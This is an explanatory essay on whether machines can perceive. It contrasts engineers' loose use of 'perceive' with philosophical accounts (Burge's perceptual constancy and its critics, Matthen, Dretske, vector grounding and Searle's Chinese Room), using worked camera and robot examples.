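# Can machines perceive? Kinds, degrees and the attribution of perception to artificial systems

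## What does it mean to say that a machine perceives?

Perception is taking in information about one's surroundings through senses such as sight, hearing and, in bats, echolocation. Engineers also apply the word to machines. Machine perception is the part of computing that deals with cameras, microphones and other sensors, and with the software that uses their signals to work out what is there. One broad engineering definition counts anything, living or built, as a perceptual system if it draws inferences about a physical environment from what a sensor delivers. This definition includes both the human visual system and a photographer's light meter.

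Many philosophers would deny that a light meter perceives anything. It responds to light, but so does a curtain that fades in the sun. These philosophers reserve the word for something more demanding, though they disagree about what it requires. "This camera perceives pedestrians" can therefore be obviously true in an engineer's sense but a bold claim in a philosopher's, and the two can argue about it at length even if they agree on how the camera works.

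### The engineers' word

The loose use of "perceive" in AI owes much to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its central notion is the agent, which has sensors, actuators (motors, screens or anything else that acts on the world) and a program that maps everything the sensors have delivered so far to an action. The textbook calls each input from the sensors a "percept", so in this sense anything that has input has percepts.

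Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 policy and standards documents. They found that most official definitions of AI descend from that textbook by way of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy body. In the OECD's 2019 version, an AI system uses input from machines or people to "perceive real and/or virtual environments" and builds models from those perceptions. The United States Congress put nearly the same phrase into law. In the U.S. Code's chapter on the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2022), AI systems perceive environments and "abstract such perceptions into models". In *A definition of AI*, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence started from a Commission text in which AI systems analyse their environment. The definition it settled on describes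 systems that act by "perceiving their environment through data acquisition".

These bodies set out to define AI rather than perception, and they use "perceive" to mean little more than "take in data". *A.I. go by many names* (2024) gives the example of a program for linear regression, the method of fitting a line through points taught in school statistics. The program technically meets the criterion of perceiving an environment because someone feeds it data. The OECD's 2019 scheme even let people serve as the sensors and actuators, so a credit-scoring program and the bank staff who act on its scores could together count as a complete system. According to Sun and colleagues, the OECD merged the "perceiving" stage with "data/input" in 2022 for simplicity. Its 2024 wording, like the EU's AI Act, describes systems as inferring from input, and the definitions seem to have lost nothing by the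 change.

Makers of self-driving cars mean more than this by "perceive". Waymo (2021), which runs driverless taxis, wrote that its radar can "instantly perceive" the speed and trajectory of a vehicle or pedestrian in snow or fog, and it lists perception as one major part of its software, alongside predicting what others will do and planning the drive. Perception in this sense involves finding out where the pedestrian is and where she is heading, which takes more than storing the radar echo and is much closer to what philosophers have in mind.

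### From signal to object

A sensor is an organ or device that responds to some form of energy. Transduction is the conversion of that energy into a signal that the rest of the system can use. For example, the retina turns light into nerve impulses, and a camera chip turns it into electric charge. The energy that arrives at the sensor is the proximal stimulus. The thing in the environment that caused it, such as a pedestrian or a number plate, is the distal object.

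The proximal stimulus does not fix the distal object. For a simple pinhole camera, the width *h* of an image on the chip is

*h* = *f* × *H* / *D*,

where *H* is the width of the object, *D* its distance and *f* the distance from the pinhole to the chip. A plate half a metre wide at ten metres and a sign one metre wide at twenty metres cast images of exactly the same width, and so do endlessly many other pairs. Shape has the same trouble. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, use the case of someone who walks around a square table. The image on the retina changes at every step, each image could have come from a table of another shape, and the whole sequence could have come from a table that was changing shape. People nonetheless see one square table. (This ability to represent a distal property as the same while the proximal stimulus changes is perceptual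 constancy, on which some theories rest nearly everything.)

In sensory registration, a state inside a system varies reliably with a stimulus and may guide a response, but does not represent anything beyond the stimulus. The metal strip in an old thermostat, for example, bends as the room warms, and its bending switches the boiler off. We can explain why the boiler stopped without supposing that the strip represents the room as warm.

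In the sense that matters to most philosophers of perception, a representation can be wrong. A perceptual state has accuracy conditions, meaning that the world would have to be a certain way for the state to be correct. Adams and Maher imagine a man called John, who is hunting for a scorpion in the Arizona desert. He looks under a rock, sees what looks like a scorpion and swings his net at it, but it is a plastic toy. He then sits down on a real scorpion. His visual experience of the toy was inaccurate, but according to Adams and Maher it makes no sense to call the pain that follows accurate or inaccurate.

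Something can carry information without having accuracy conditions. A fossil thigh bone carries information about the size and shape of the dinosaur's original bone, because the original shaped it, but the fossil cannot be mistaken about that bone. If a palaeontologist misreads the fossil, the mistake is hers. The philosopher Tyler Burge, whose *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) set the terms for much of this debate, makes a similar point about simple devices. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he allows that one can contrive accuracy conditions for a thermostat or a plant, but objects that they would explain nothing about what it does. Not everyone accepts that even human perception has accuracy conditions. Charles Travis, whose essays Wilson (2014) reviewed in *Perception*, argues that perceptual experience, as distinct from the judgements people base on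 it, does not represent at all.

The word "represents" causes a lot of confusion here. Burge and Burge (2022) complain in *Shape, Perspective, and What Is and Is Not Perceived* that writers use it both for mere sensitivity ("tracks", "carries information about") and for perception itself. It is easy to conflate the two when discussing AI. If a researcher can read a car's distance off the numbers inside a network, those numbers carry information about distance. The claim that the network perceptually represents the distance is stronger and needs further argument.

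Finally, perception requires a subject, which is the whole to which perceiving is attributed, as opposed to a part that only processes signals for it. For example, a person sees a table, but her retina doesn't. Usage varies for machines. Waymo attributes perception to the radar, while Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, writes that two robotaxis "perceive the world very differently", which makes the car the subject.

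### How AI models take in images and text

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. In a common design, software first cuts the picture into square patches; a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A trained network called a vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers and adjusts each list in light of the others, so what it computes for a patch of fur can depend on the ear next to it. Another step converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the user's question and writes its answer piece by piece. Training consists largely of matching pictures with text. Trott points out in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)* that this training is usually passive, meaning that the model does not explore an environment or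 seek out information. A text-only model has no image encoder. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token and works on those lists. Inside the language model, a patch of sky and the word "sky" are therefore both lists of numbers, but light from the sky helped produce the patch, whereas a person typed the word.

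### Six cases and four questions

The same few examples come up again and again in arguments about what perceives:

- A thermostat switches the heating on and off at a set temperature. It is the stock example of a device that responds without perceiving.
- A number-plate camera photographs passing cars and turns the plates into strings of characters.
- A self-driving car combines several sensors, keeps track of moving things around it and steers by the result.
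- A vision-language model describes pictures and answers questions about them.
- A text-only model has had no input but text, in training or in use.
- A jumping spider, a hunter often only a few millimetres long, stalks its prey by sight. Burge (2014), in *Perception*, placed the simplest animals known to perceive among certain arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders.

People ask at least four questions about such cases, often without separating them. The most basic is whether the system perceives at all, and high performance does not settle it. A man with cataracts who cannot read a number plate at five metres still perceives, though badly. A number-plate camera may read plates more reliably than any police officer, but whether it perceives is still an open question.

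Range, resolution and error rate measure how well a system perceives, which is a separate question from whether it perceives at all. A philosopher could accept Waymo's claim that its radar has unmatched resolution, range and field of view, and still think that the radar perceives nothing.

It is hard to establish what a system perceives, even when the system is a person. When a round dinner plate is tilted, its image on the retina becomes an ellipse. Does the viewer perceive the ellipse as well as the round plate? In 2020 the psychologists Morales, Bax and Firestone argued for something close to yes. Their subjects took longer to tell a circle from an ellipse when the circle was tilted so that both had the same elliptical outline. Burge and Burge replied that other cues, such as shading and visible edges, were also weaker in the slower trials, and that subjects were less accurate in them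 (94.6% against 98.5% in the first experiment). On their view, which they present as the consensus of vision science, people perceive the plate's shape and its tilt, and merely sense the elliptical image. They add that introspection cannot settle such questions, which depend on what states the best causal explanation of vision needs. That is encouraging for anyone who studies machines, because a number-plate camera cannot report on an inner life, but researchers can inspect its workings to investigate whether it perceives plates, characters or only patches of dark and light.

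Another question is whether perceiving is all-or-nothing, like being a prime number, or a matter of degree, like being tall. If it is all-or-nothing, each of the six cases either counts as perceiving or doesn't, however much the perceivers differ in skill. If it comes in degrees, "does the car perceive?" may have no yes-or-no answer, and it would be better to ask how far the car perceives and in which respects.

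### Where consciousness comes in

Some theorists first ask whether a system perceives, and treat whether it is conscious as a further question. Others hold that perceiving requires consciousness. A long tradition starts from what perceiving is like for the person who does it. P. F. Strawson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception*, held that mature sensory experience presents itself as "an immediate consciousness of the existence of things outside us". If perception is a kind of conscious experience, then a machine without consciousness perceives nothing, however good its sensors are.

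Burge takes the opposite view, that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for perception. A percept can in principle be unconscious, and a person can be conscious of something that she senses without perceiving it, as with the elliptical look of the tilted plate. Vision scientists have begun to feel pressure to say whether they mean conscious experience when they speak of perception. In *Phenomenology and philosophy for perceptionists*, an editorial in the journal *Perception*, Meese (2026) treats AI systems as perceptual agents and asks for more clarity about consciousness in scientific and public discussion of them. The choice of definition affects how one would investigate whether a self-driving car perceives. Someone who agrees with Burge can settle the question by studying the car's sensors, software and errors, without deciding whether it is conscious, but someone who takes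 perception to be conscious experience would need a theory of consciousness before that evidence could show that the car perceives.

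## What separates perceiving from merely registering a stimulus?

Tyler Burge thinks we can find out whether something perceives by studying how it works, mainly by looking for perceptual constancy. In *Origins of Objectivity* and *Perception: First Form of Mind* (2022), he treats perception as objective sensory representation by the individual. "Representation" means that the state has accuracy conditions. "Objective" means that it concerns something beyond the perceiver's own sensors, such as a table rather than the light it reflects onto the retina. "By the individual" means that the perceiver is the whole animal, not a part of its visual system.

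Burge requires little of a perceiver in one respect, because he thinks a sense such as vision can represent objects on its own. On his account, a percept has one element that picks out a particular thing and another that attributes something to it, a little like the phrase "that round thing", but the perceiver needs no words or concepts for either. Earlier philosophers, among them P. F. Strawson, W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, held that nobody can represent an object without some general understanding of objects, such as what would count as meeting the same one again. That requirement would rule out babies and most animals.

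### Why constancy matters to Burge

A surface's luminance, the amount of light it sends to the eye, is the product of the light falling on it and the share it reflects. A white page that reflects 90% of 100 units of light sends back 90 units, and so does a dark grey card that reflects 30% of 300 units. People can still usually tell the two apart. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, illustrate how vision might do this with a theory from the psychologist Alan Gilchrist and his colleagues, in which the visual system treats the highest luminance in view as white and scales everything else from there. This rule works well when the scene contains something white. It also predicts the illusion that a grey card looks white whenever it is the brightest thing in view.

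Burge calls rules like this formation principles. The visual system conforms to them without representing them, as the planets do with Kepler's laws. To explain why someone sees the page correctly and the card incorrectly, a psychologist has to mention what the person's visual state attributes to each surface, and such an attribution can be right or wrong. A thermostat's behavior can be explained without mentioning any such attribution. Burge concludes that constancy is sufficient for perception and conjectures that it is also necessary.

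### A camera that works out height

Suppose a camera has a 50 mm lens. A person 1.8 m tall who stands 10 m away makes an image 9 mm high on the chip, and at 20 m the same person makes an image of only 4.5 mm. To get back from the image to the person, we turn the pinhole formula around, using heights instead of widths and the lens's focal length for *f*:

*H* = *h* × *D* / *f*

This gives 9 mm × 10 m / 50 mm = 1.8 m in the first case and 4.5 mm × 20 m / 50 mm = 1.8 m in the second. If we add a laser rangefinder, which times a pulse of light to the person and back, the camera can do this calculation by itself. Its output then stays at 1.8 m while the image shrinks by half, which is size constancy. The output can also be wrong. If the pulse bounces off a window 5 m away while the person stands at 20 m, the camera will print 0.45 m.

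One reason to doubt that the camera perceives height is that Burge describes perception as overcoming underdetermination, which arises because the same proximal stimulus could have many distal causes. The camera with the rangefinder has no underdetermination to overcome, because it has both image size and distance, which together determine the height.

A cheaper camera has no rangefinder. It sits 1.5 m above the ground, and its software assumes that the ground is flat and that people stand on it. The feet of a person 10 m away appear 7.5 mm below the horizon in the image, so the software calculates the distance as 50 mm × 1.5 m / 7.5 mm = 10 m and the height as 1.8 m. If the person steps onto a box half a metre high, still 10 m away, the feet appear only 5 mm below the horizon, and the software calculates a distance of 15 m and a height of 2.7 m.

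The cheaper camera is closer to what Burge describes. It relies on an assumption about the world that is usually true, and the same assumption explains both its successes and its illusion. Strangely, though, adding a rangefinder would make the camera more accurate but weaken the case that it perceives.

Ganson and colleagues found the same difficulty in human vision. When both eyes look at a nearby point, they turn inwards, and the visual system can use the angle between their lines of sight to work out how far away the point is. For a point straight ahead,

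*D* = *a* / (2 × tan(*θ*/2)),

where *a* is the distance between the eyes and *θ* the angle. With eyes 63 mm apart, the angle is about 3.6° for a point at 1 m and 0.6° at 6 m, roughly the distance beyond which this method, called convergence, stops being useful. The calculation is pure geometry and needs no assumption about what the world is usually like. Yet Burge presents convergence as one of the simplest examples of constancy.

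Burge replies that the stimulus still underdetermines what is there, because the geometry cannot guarantee that there is anything at the point where the eyes are aimed, and abnormal stimulation can produce illusions. Ganson and colleagues seem right to answer that this does not make the distance to that point underdetermined. Burge's reply has some force for the rangefinder, whose calculation gives the person's height only if the pulse came back from the person. But every instrument depends on conditions like this. A thermostat works only if nobody is bending its strip by hand, so if depending on such a condition were enough for perception, thermostats would perceive too.

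Burge's requirement that the individual perceive gives him another reason to hesitate over both cameras. An animal's visual system forms a percept without the animal doing anything, but the percept belongs to the animal. Burge connects this with action, because percepts present goals, obstacles and threats to a creature that eats, mates and navigates as a whole. A camera on a tripod that prints "1.8 m" does none of this, and only the people who read the number have a use for it.

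A delivery robot might use the same camera to slow down near anyone shorter than 1.3 m, because children run about unpredictably. A person's height now guides the movement of the whole machine, which makes it more plausible that the robot perceives it. Whether the robot meets Burge's requirement depends on which of the animal functions he lists are essential, since it navigates but doesn't eat or mate.

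The philosopher John McDowell raises a related objection even about humans. He holds that psychologists describe representations in parts of the brain, and that these may make perception possible without being perception. Burge answers that psychologists take themselves to be explaining perception itself, and that they test their theories against what people say they see. This answer helps little with the robot, because engineers often use "perceive" for any intake of data, and the robot reports only what they have programmed it to report.

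### Does constancy mark the line?

Constancy is a useful test for perception only if we can identify it before we know whether a creature perceives. Burge does not always treat it that way. Salmon find their home stream partly by smell, and they recognise it even though the mixture of chemicals in the water keeps shifting, which looks like constancy. Burge says it only mimics constancy, because true constancy requires genuine representation and, as far as anyone knows, no state of the salmon's sense of smell fixes both the direction and the distance of a source. But constancy was supposed to tell us where there is genuine representation.

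Ganson and colleagues raise a similar problem about fruit flies. A fly turns to follow movement in the scene around it, but its own turning also makes the scene sweep across its eyes. Unless its nervous system can tell the two apart, every turn will cause another. The nervous system solves this by subtracting the motion due to the fly's own turn from the total. If the image drifts by 30 degrees per second and the turn accounts for all 30, the scene is still. Psychologists treat this ability as constancy of direction, but the nervous system doesn't have to infer anything about the environment, because it already has the signal that triggered the turn. Burge says that similar cases involve computation without representation. Ganson and colleagues call this claim ad hoc, and it is hard to see an independent justification for it.

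Elsewhere Burge uses a broader notion of constancy, which includes seeing a red circle and a blue square as equally far away although they stimulate the eye very differently. Ganson and colleagues object that psychologists recognise no such constancy. They add that if any stable response counts, taste has constancy too, since a drinker can still detect the juniper in a gin when it is slightly diluted. Burge does not want taste to qualify as perception this easily.

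Constancy can also arise without any reconstruction of the distal object. Suppose the same light *I* falls on two surfaces that reflect shares *R*₁ and *R*₂ of it. The ratio of their luminances is

(*I* × *R*₁) / (*I* × *R*₂) = *R*₁ / *R*₂,

and the illumination cancels out. A device that responded only to this ratio would give the same output at dawn and at noon, although it would only be registering a feature of the light that reached it. In 1994 the vision scientists David Foster and Sérgio Nascimento showed that ratios of activity in the eye's colour receptors could in principle support colour constancy like this, at least for relations between colours. Buccella (2020), in *Perceptual constancy*, generalises the idea. She argues that constancy is the capacity to track relations that stay the same within a scene, or between the scene and the perceiver, and that perceivers often bring these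 relations out by moving.

Ratios alone do not fully explain Burge's examples. A ratio of three to one fits both a white page beside a grey card and a grey card beside a black one. To see a particular shade, the visual system also needs something like Gilchrist's rule that the brightest surface is white. Burge can therefore still say that vision goes beyond the stimulus in some cases, but constancy alone no longer distinguishes these cases from registration. An AI model might pass a constancy test by relying on an assumption about the world or merely on a ratio in the image, and we would have to look inside it to find out which.

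### Being able to get it wrong

In "Objective Perception", the philosopher John Haugeland distinguished recognising something from responding to it. Someone who recognises a thing can also misrecognise it, he wrote, but a mere response to what is there cannot be mistaken. We can usually describe a response as a response to several different things. A gate that opens for a certain number plate also opens for a pattern of dark marks, and for the light those marks reflect. A system can be right or wrong only if there is something in particular it is supposed to recognise.

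Adams and Maher use this to object to Burge. Mammals shiver when their body temperature drops, but shivering can go wrong by starting when there has been no drop. Burge would agree that shivering doesn't represent anything. He would say that it concerns the animal's own body, whereas shape constancy concerns a distal object and separates how things are from how they appear. Adams and Maher reply that the image on the retina is as real as the table, so a mechanism that separates the two distinguishes one real thing from another, not appearance from reality.

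They also doubt that variation in the proximal stimulus matters. A sphere has the same outline from every side, and it would be odd if we perceived cubes but not spheres. This example is less damaging than it looks, because the image of a sphere still changes size as we walk towards it. Burge also asks only for a capacity to cope with variation, which someone can have without always using it.

Adams and Maher also argue that a state is accurate or inaccurate in its own right only if it belongs to a system that can change what it does in response to its own errors. If somebody says that a window should be shut, the window falls short of a norm but can't do anything about it, whereas a person who thinks "I should shut my mouth" can. Constancy mechanisms don't meet this condition, because they keep misjudging size in the same regular ways.

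The cheaper camera fails for the same reason. It will report 2.7 m for as long as the person stands on the box, and only an engineer can correct the error. Suppose the camera also has a rangefinder, and stops assuming flat ground at that spot when its two distance estimates differ, at 15 m and 10 m. It then changes its behaviour in response to an error, so it seems to satisfy the definition. It responds only to a disagreement between two readings, which could agree and both be wrong, but the same is true of people who check what they see by touch.

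Burge complains that stricter theories in general over-intellectualise perception, and he could say the same here, since an animal might see a cube perfectly well without any way to check what it sees. Adams and Maher deny that correction requires thoughts about accuracy. They mention some evidence that adult vervet monkeys punish their young for false alarm calls, which might make the young monkeys' vision subject to a standard of accuracy, but they leave open whether it does.

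### Seeing for the sake of action

Burge's critics have also asked why the function of perception should be accuracy. Many philosophers explain the content of a sensory state by its proper function, which is what the state is for, given the history that explains why it exists. Burge thinks this cannot account for accuracy. A prey animal may do better if its predator detector goes off too often, because running away needlessly does little harm, while missing a predator can be fatal. Each false alarm is then inaccurate, even though the system is working as it should.

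Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, accepts that usefulness differs from accuracy and asks what justifies Burge in tying perception to accuracy. She draws on the philosopher Kathleen Akins, who studied our sense of temperature. If that sense worked like a thermometer, a slight rise in temperature would produce a slight change in its signal. It doesn't, and Akins concludes that most of our senses indicate how something is affecting us, not what it is like. Springle's other example is Active Vision, an approach in which engineers build vision systems for particular tasks. One such system can keep a surveillance camera pointed at a suspect without identifying what it is following.

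Springle also disputes how much constancy there is. People asked to judge how big a distant object looks tend to underestimate its size, but when asked how big it really is, they get it right or overestimate. Children learn to reason about how distance affects apparent size between the ages of five and ten, and those who cannot yet do so give the same answer to both questions. In 1902 the psychologist Franz Hillebrand asked people to lay cords on a table so that they looked parallel. People set the cords further apart at the far end, which suggests that visual space shrinks with distance. Springle infers that vision probably does not deliver true sizes, and that adults use judgement to make up the difference.

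This evidence counts against full constancy in vision, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that percepts have accuracy conditions. If a person 20 m away looks 1.6 m tall but is really 1.8 m, we would naturally say that vision got the height slightly wrong, which presupposes that it attributed a height. Frogs support Springle's view better. Burge counts them as perceivers, but Springle cites reports that biologists who study frog brains say a good deal about whether a frog's response is appropriate and little about whether its state is accurate. She suggests that percepts are more like instructions than descriptions. An instruction is appropriate if carrying it out in that situation would meet the perceiver's need.

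On this view, the delivery robot would not need to represent anybody as 1.2 m tall. A state that made it slow down at the right moments would be enough, provided that slowing down met one of the robot's own needs. This requirement is a serious obstacle for machines, because a surveillance camera guides its own movements very well but serves only its owners' needs.

### Perception without content

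Ganson and colleagues go further and reject Burge's argument that perceptual states have accuracy conditions. The main rival to Burge's account is the relational view, on which seeing a scorpion consists in standing in a certain relation to it. Someone who hallucinates a scorpion does not stand in that relation, so on this view seeing and hallucinating a scorpion share no state that is accurate in one case and inaccurate in the other.

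Ganson and colleagues borrow part of their argument from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who asked when the meaning of a state helps to explain behaviour. A rat in a maze learns that white walls lead to treats and starts heading for white walls. If the treats stopped, the rat would stop doing this, so what the sight of white indicates helps to explain what the rat does. The bacterium *E. coli* moves towards suitable temperatures, but if a change in its surroundings altered what its internal states indicated, it would carry on exactly as before. They point out that a purely instinctive response can be just as rigid, even when constancy mechanisms trigger it. In such cases the state may well have a meaning, but that meaning doesn't help to explain the behaviour.

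We can run this test on the camera with the rangefinder by swapping its lens for a 100 mm one without updating the software. A person 1.8 m tall standing 10 m away now forms an 18 mm image, but the software still divides by the old focal length of 50 mm, so it will report a height of 3.6 m until somebody intervenes. On Dretske's view, a machine would have to learn from the consequences, for example by adjusting its calculation after repeatedly stopping for people it measured as too tall for a doorway that they in fact fit through. Burge objects that representation cannot begin with learning, because the rat must already be able to see that the walls are white before it can learn that white walls lead to treats.

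The argument from rigid behaviour shows at most that constancy does not guarantee content that explains something. It doesn't show that perception has no content, and Ganson and colleagues claim only that Burge's main argument for content fails. The relational view by itself also leaves open whether a camera, which is related to what it photographs, could stand in the right relation to a person.

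### Sensing something as distinct from oneself

In *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive*, Matthen holds that a subject perceives a thing when it senses that thing as distinct from itself, a criterion that doesn't rely on constancy. Sensing alone requires only special organs that put the subject into different states in different circumstances, where each state has the biological function of triggering the normal response to its circumstance. A state can trigger the normal response to something outside the body without representing it as outside, which is why Matthen denies that plants perceive.

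The sense of being distinct comes from space. I cannot walk towards something that is part of me, and a thing that is over there while I am here must be something else. Matthen describes two systems that provide this sense. The body schema lets an animal move its limbs in relation to things within reach, and the cognitive map is an internal layout of places that includes the animal's own position. He contrasts using a map with following a gradient, as when we track down a bad smell in the kitchen by moving to wherever it gets stronger, without representing where the source is. A map allows for shortcuts. In a 1985 study, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman led a 31-month-old girl, blind from birth, from her mother to several objects in a room and back each time. When they then asked her to go from the table to the basket, she went more or less straight there, although she had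 never taken that route.

Burge criticised Strawson and others for requiring that perceivers represent the difference between themselves and the world. Matthen doesn't require the animal to think about this difference, because it lies in the layout of the map, which birds and mammals have from birth. One's own hand is a more awkward case for his definition. I seem to perceive my hand when I look at it, but I don't sense it as distinct from me, so the definition read literally would not count this as perception.

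The camera with the rangefinder measures how far away the person is, but it has no map showing both itself and the person, and it makes no movements that such a map could guide. A delivery robot comes much closer to perceiving if it plots its own position among the things around it, remembers a bollard hidden behind a van, and drives around both. It is still an open question whether a marker in the middle of a map represents the robot *as itself* or is only the point from which the software measures.

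Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Sentience*, propose a different distinction, between how things appear to a system and what the system takes to be real. Their topic is sentience, which they define by its function, and they hypothesize that it evolved to keep these two apart. They illustrate this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. The kind of system Demin and colleagues have in mind would store a model of reality and weigh new signals against it according to how reliable each seems, without ever discarding the signals.

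For instance, the cheaper camera estimates the height of a colleague standing on a box at 2.7 m, while its stored model gives her height as 1.8 m. If it gives the model three times the weight of the new estimate, it settles on (2.7 + 3 × 1.8) / 4, or about 2.0 m. It also keeps 2.7 m as her apparent height from its current position. To judge reliability, Demin and colleagues suggest adding a second network that reads the activity of the first and outputs the probability that the first is right. Engineers could train this second network by checking one sense against another, or by checking whether things change as they should when the machine moves. These are design sketches, and the paper does not report a working system.

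This comes close to what Adams and Maher said constancy mechanisms lack: a distinction between appearance and reality, and a way to respond to errors. This requirement is independent of Matthen's distinction between self and other. A robot could map itself and its surroundings well but overwrite each estimate as soon as a better one came in, so nothing in it would correspond to how things merely look. A camera fixed to a wall could keep appearance and reality apart without representing itself. Demin and colleagues would count the robot's shortcoming against its sentience but not necessarily its perception, since they accept that an agent without sentience may still manage some perceptual tasks.

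## Must a perceiver be alive, have a body or be conscious?

A robot could map its own position, detect its own errors and distinguish appearance from reality, but some philosophers think it still couldn't perceive, simply because it is a machine. They disagree about what it lacks. The main candidates are an evolutionary history, internal states whose meaning doesn't depend on the machine's users, a living body and consciousness.

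### Does a perceiver need ancestors?

A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. Flies and pellets both produce the state in its visual system that triggers the snap. If that state meant whatever it correlates with, it would mean "fly or pellet" and the frog would never be wrong. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske dealt with this problem by appealing to history. Frogs have the state today because it helped their ancestors get food, and pellets are not food, so snapping at one is a mistake.

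Mechanical devices such as number-plate cameras did not evolve, so if perception requires a proper function that comes from evolution, none of them can perceive anything. Dilworth (2006) makes this point in *A reflexive dispositional analysis of mechanistic perception* and takes it as a reason to look for another theory. But even the philosophers he has in mind allow functions to have other sources. Millikan holds that artefacts can also have proper functions, which they derive from their makers' purposes. Dretske thought that a machine could in principle acquire functions of its own by learning, though it could not have them when it was first built.

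Dretske's *Machines and the mental* (1985) contains a different argument against machines, about a police dog that sniffs out marijuana. When the dog wags its tail at a suitcase, the officer comes to believe that it contains marijuana. Some state of the dog's brain occurs just when marijuana is near, so in one sense the state means that marijuana is near, and the state makes the tail move. Dretske thought this was not enough for the dog to believe what the officer believes. The dog's state has the right content, he wrote, but "it isn't this content that wags the tail". He argued that when he himself smells marijuana and wags his finger, he does it because of what his inner state means. Beckermann quotes the passage in full in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*. Dretske put machines in the same class as the dog.

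This would be a strange reason to deny that machines perceive, because the dog plainly smells the marijuana. Dretske accepts that the dog can sense the drug and denies only that it has the concepts needed for a belief about it. A machine in the dog's position would have no thoughts about marijuana, but the argument does not rule out that it could smell the drug.

Beckermann doubts that the argument works even for belief. If the meaning of a sign could produce an action by itself, someone who shouts "Fire!" at one sign of fire would have to shout it at every sign with the same meaning, including sentences in languages she has never learned. Dretske gives the example of a doorbell, whose meaning affects us because we have learned that it goes with visitors. Beckermann replies with the example of a dog, Hasso, who similarly learns that a bell goes with a full bowl in the kitchen. If Hasso's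 owner starts ringing the bell only when it rains, the bell's meaning changes, but Hasso will still run to the kitchen. The response depends on the meaning that a person or a dog has learned to associate with the sign.

Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, similarly required that symbols have a relevance for the entity manipulating them. A thermostat fails this test because it has not learned anything. Whether a machine that learns passes depends on what its learning consists in.

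### Training as selection

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the lists of numbers inside an AI model could be about anything in the world. They give two conditions for an internal state to be about something. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system to persist or reproduce.

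To see how training might select a state, suppose a delivery robot has an internal signal *s* that is 1 when somebody is within five metres and 0 otherwise. Another signal, *r*, depends only on the time of day. The robot's braking command is

*b* = *w* × *s* + *u* × *r*,

where the weights *w* and *u* settle how much each signal counts. The engineers want *b* to be 1 when somebody is near and 0 otherwise. After each trial, a training program adjusts the weights to make the squared error smaller. For *w*, the rule is

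new *w* = *w* + 2 × 0.1 × (target − *b*) × *s*,

where 0.1 is the step size. If *w* starts at 0.2 and *r* is 0, the first trial with a person nearby has an error of 0.8 and raises *w* to 0.36. The next such trial raises it to about 0.49, and after many more it will be close to 1. If people turn up at all hours, *u* rises in some trials and falls in others, and it ends up near 0.

The signal *s* now controls the brakes because it carries information about people. If a cardboard figure triggers *s*, the robot has made the same sort of mistake as the frog. The outcome depends on the details of the training, though. If people had approached the robot only at noon, and *r* had been 1 only at noon, *r* would have predicted them as well as *s* did, and the program would have strengthened both weights.

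Coelho Mollo and Millière's most straightforward case is the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. This training aims partly at factual accuracy, so the internal states that survive it do so partly because they carry information about how things are. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither a camera nor a body is necessary or sufficient for this. A model that takes in pixels may represent only patterns of pixels if it has the wrong learning history. A language model that passes commands to a robot's separate controller does not start to represent anything new merely because the robot moves.

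Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in robots that learn perception and action together. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they mention Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from Physical Intelligence. Engineers train these systems on a mixture of images, language, readings of the robot's posture, recorded movements and descriptions of tasks. Training preserves some internal states because they lead the robot to movements that achieve the intended result. Such a robot is much closer to the frog than a chatbot is, because its success depends on what happens when it moves.

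Two readers of the post were unconvinced. One wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. The other, Wojciech Kryszak, asked about PID controllers, the standard devices that hold a car at a set speed or an oven at a set temperature. A PID controller computes its correction from the present error *e*, the errors it has accumulated and the rate at which the error is changing:

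correction = *K*ₚ × *e* + *K*ᵢ × ∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d × d*e*/d*t*

An engineer tries values for the three constants and keeps those that work. Kryszak asks how this controller differs from the AI model if such tuning counts as selection for guiding successful behaviour.

There may be no difference in principle. The controller's error signal carries information about the car's speed, and the engineer kept the settings because they used that information well, so the two conditions seem to give the signal content. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, since they claim only to explain how a state can be about something and say that having such states doesn't require a mind. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that they have picked out the right kind of grounding but maintains that the grounding problem remains unsolved.

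Training therefore answers the argument from evolution, if the argument is that machines cannot have states that are for something, but it does not make the cruise control a perceiver. Burge would still ask whether the state belongs to the whole machine and takes part in a constancy. The frog's ancestors also benefited from catching flies, whereas the robot's weights were kept because they reduced an error that engineers chose to measure. This invites the objection that the robot's states have meaning only for the engineers.

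### Searle's objection

John Searle is the best-known defender of this objection. In his Chinese Room thought experiment of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to assemble strings of characters that they take for sensible answers, though he understands none of it. Searle concludes that a computer following a program understands nothing either, because it too has only rules for shuffling symbols. He thought that putting the computer in a robot with a camera would not help. The man would receive extra symbols that happened to come from the camera, and would send out others that happened to move the robot's arms.

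Searle later argued that even computation, the shuffling of symbols, exists only for an observer. *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, summarises his argument that nothing in physics makes a voltage a symbol. In a number-plate camera's memory, a high voltage counts as 1 and a low one as 0 because engineers agreed on that convention, and they could have agreed on the opposite. If computation exists only for an observer, it cannot give a machine's states their meaning.

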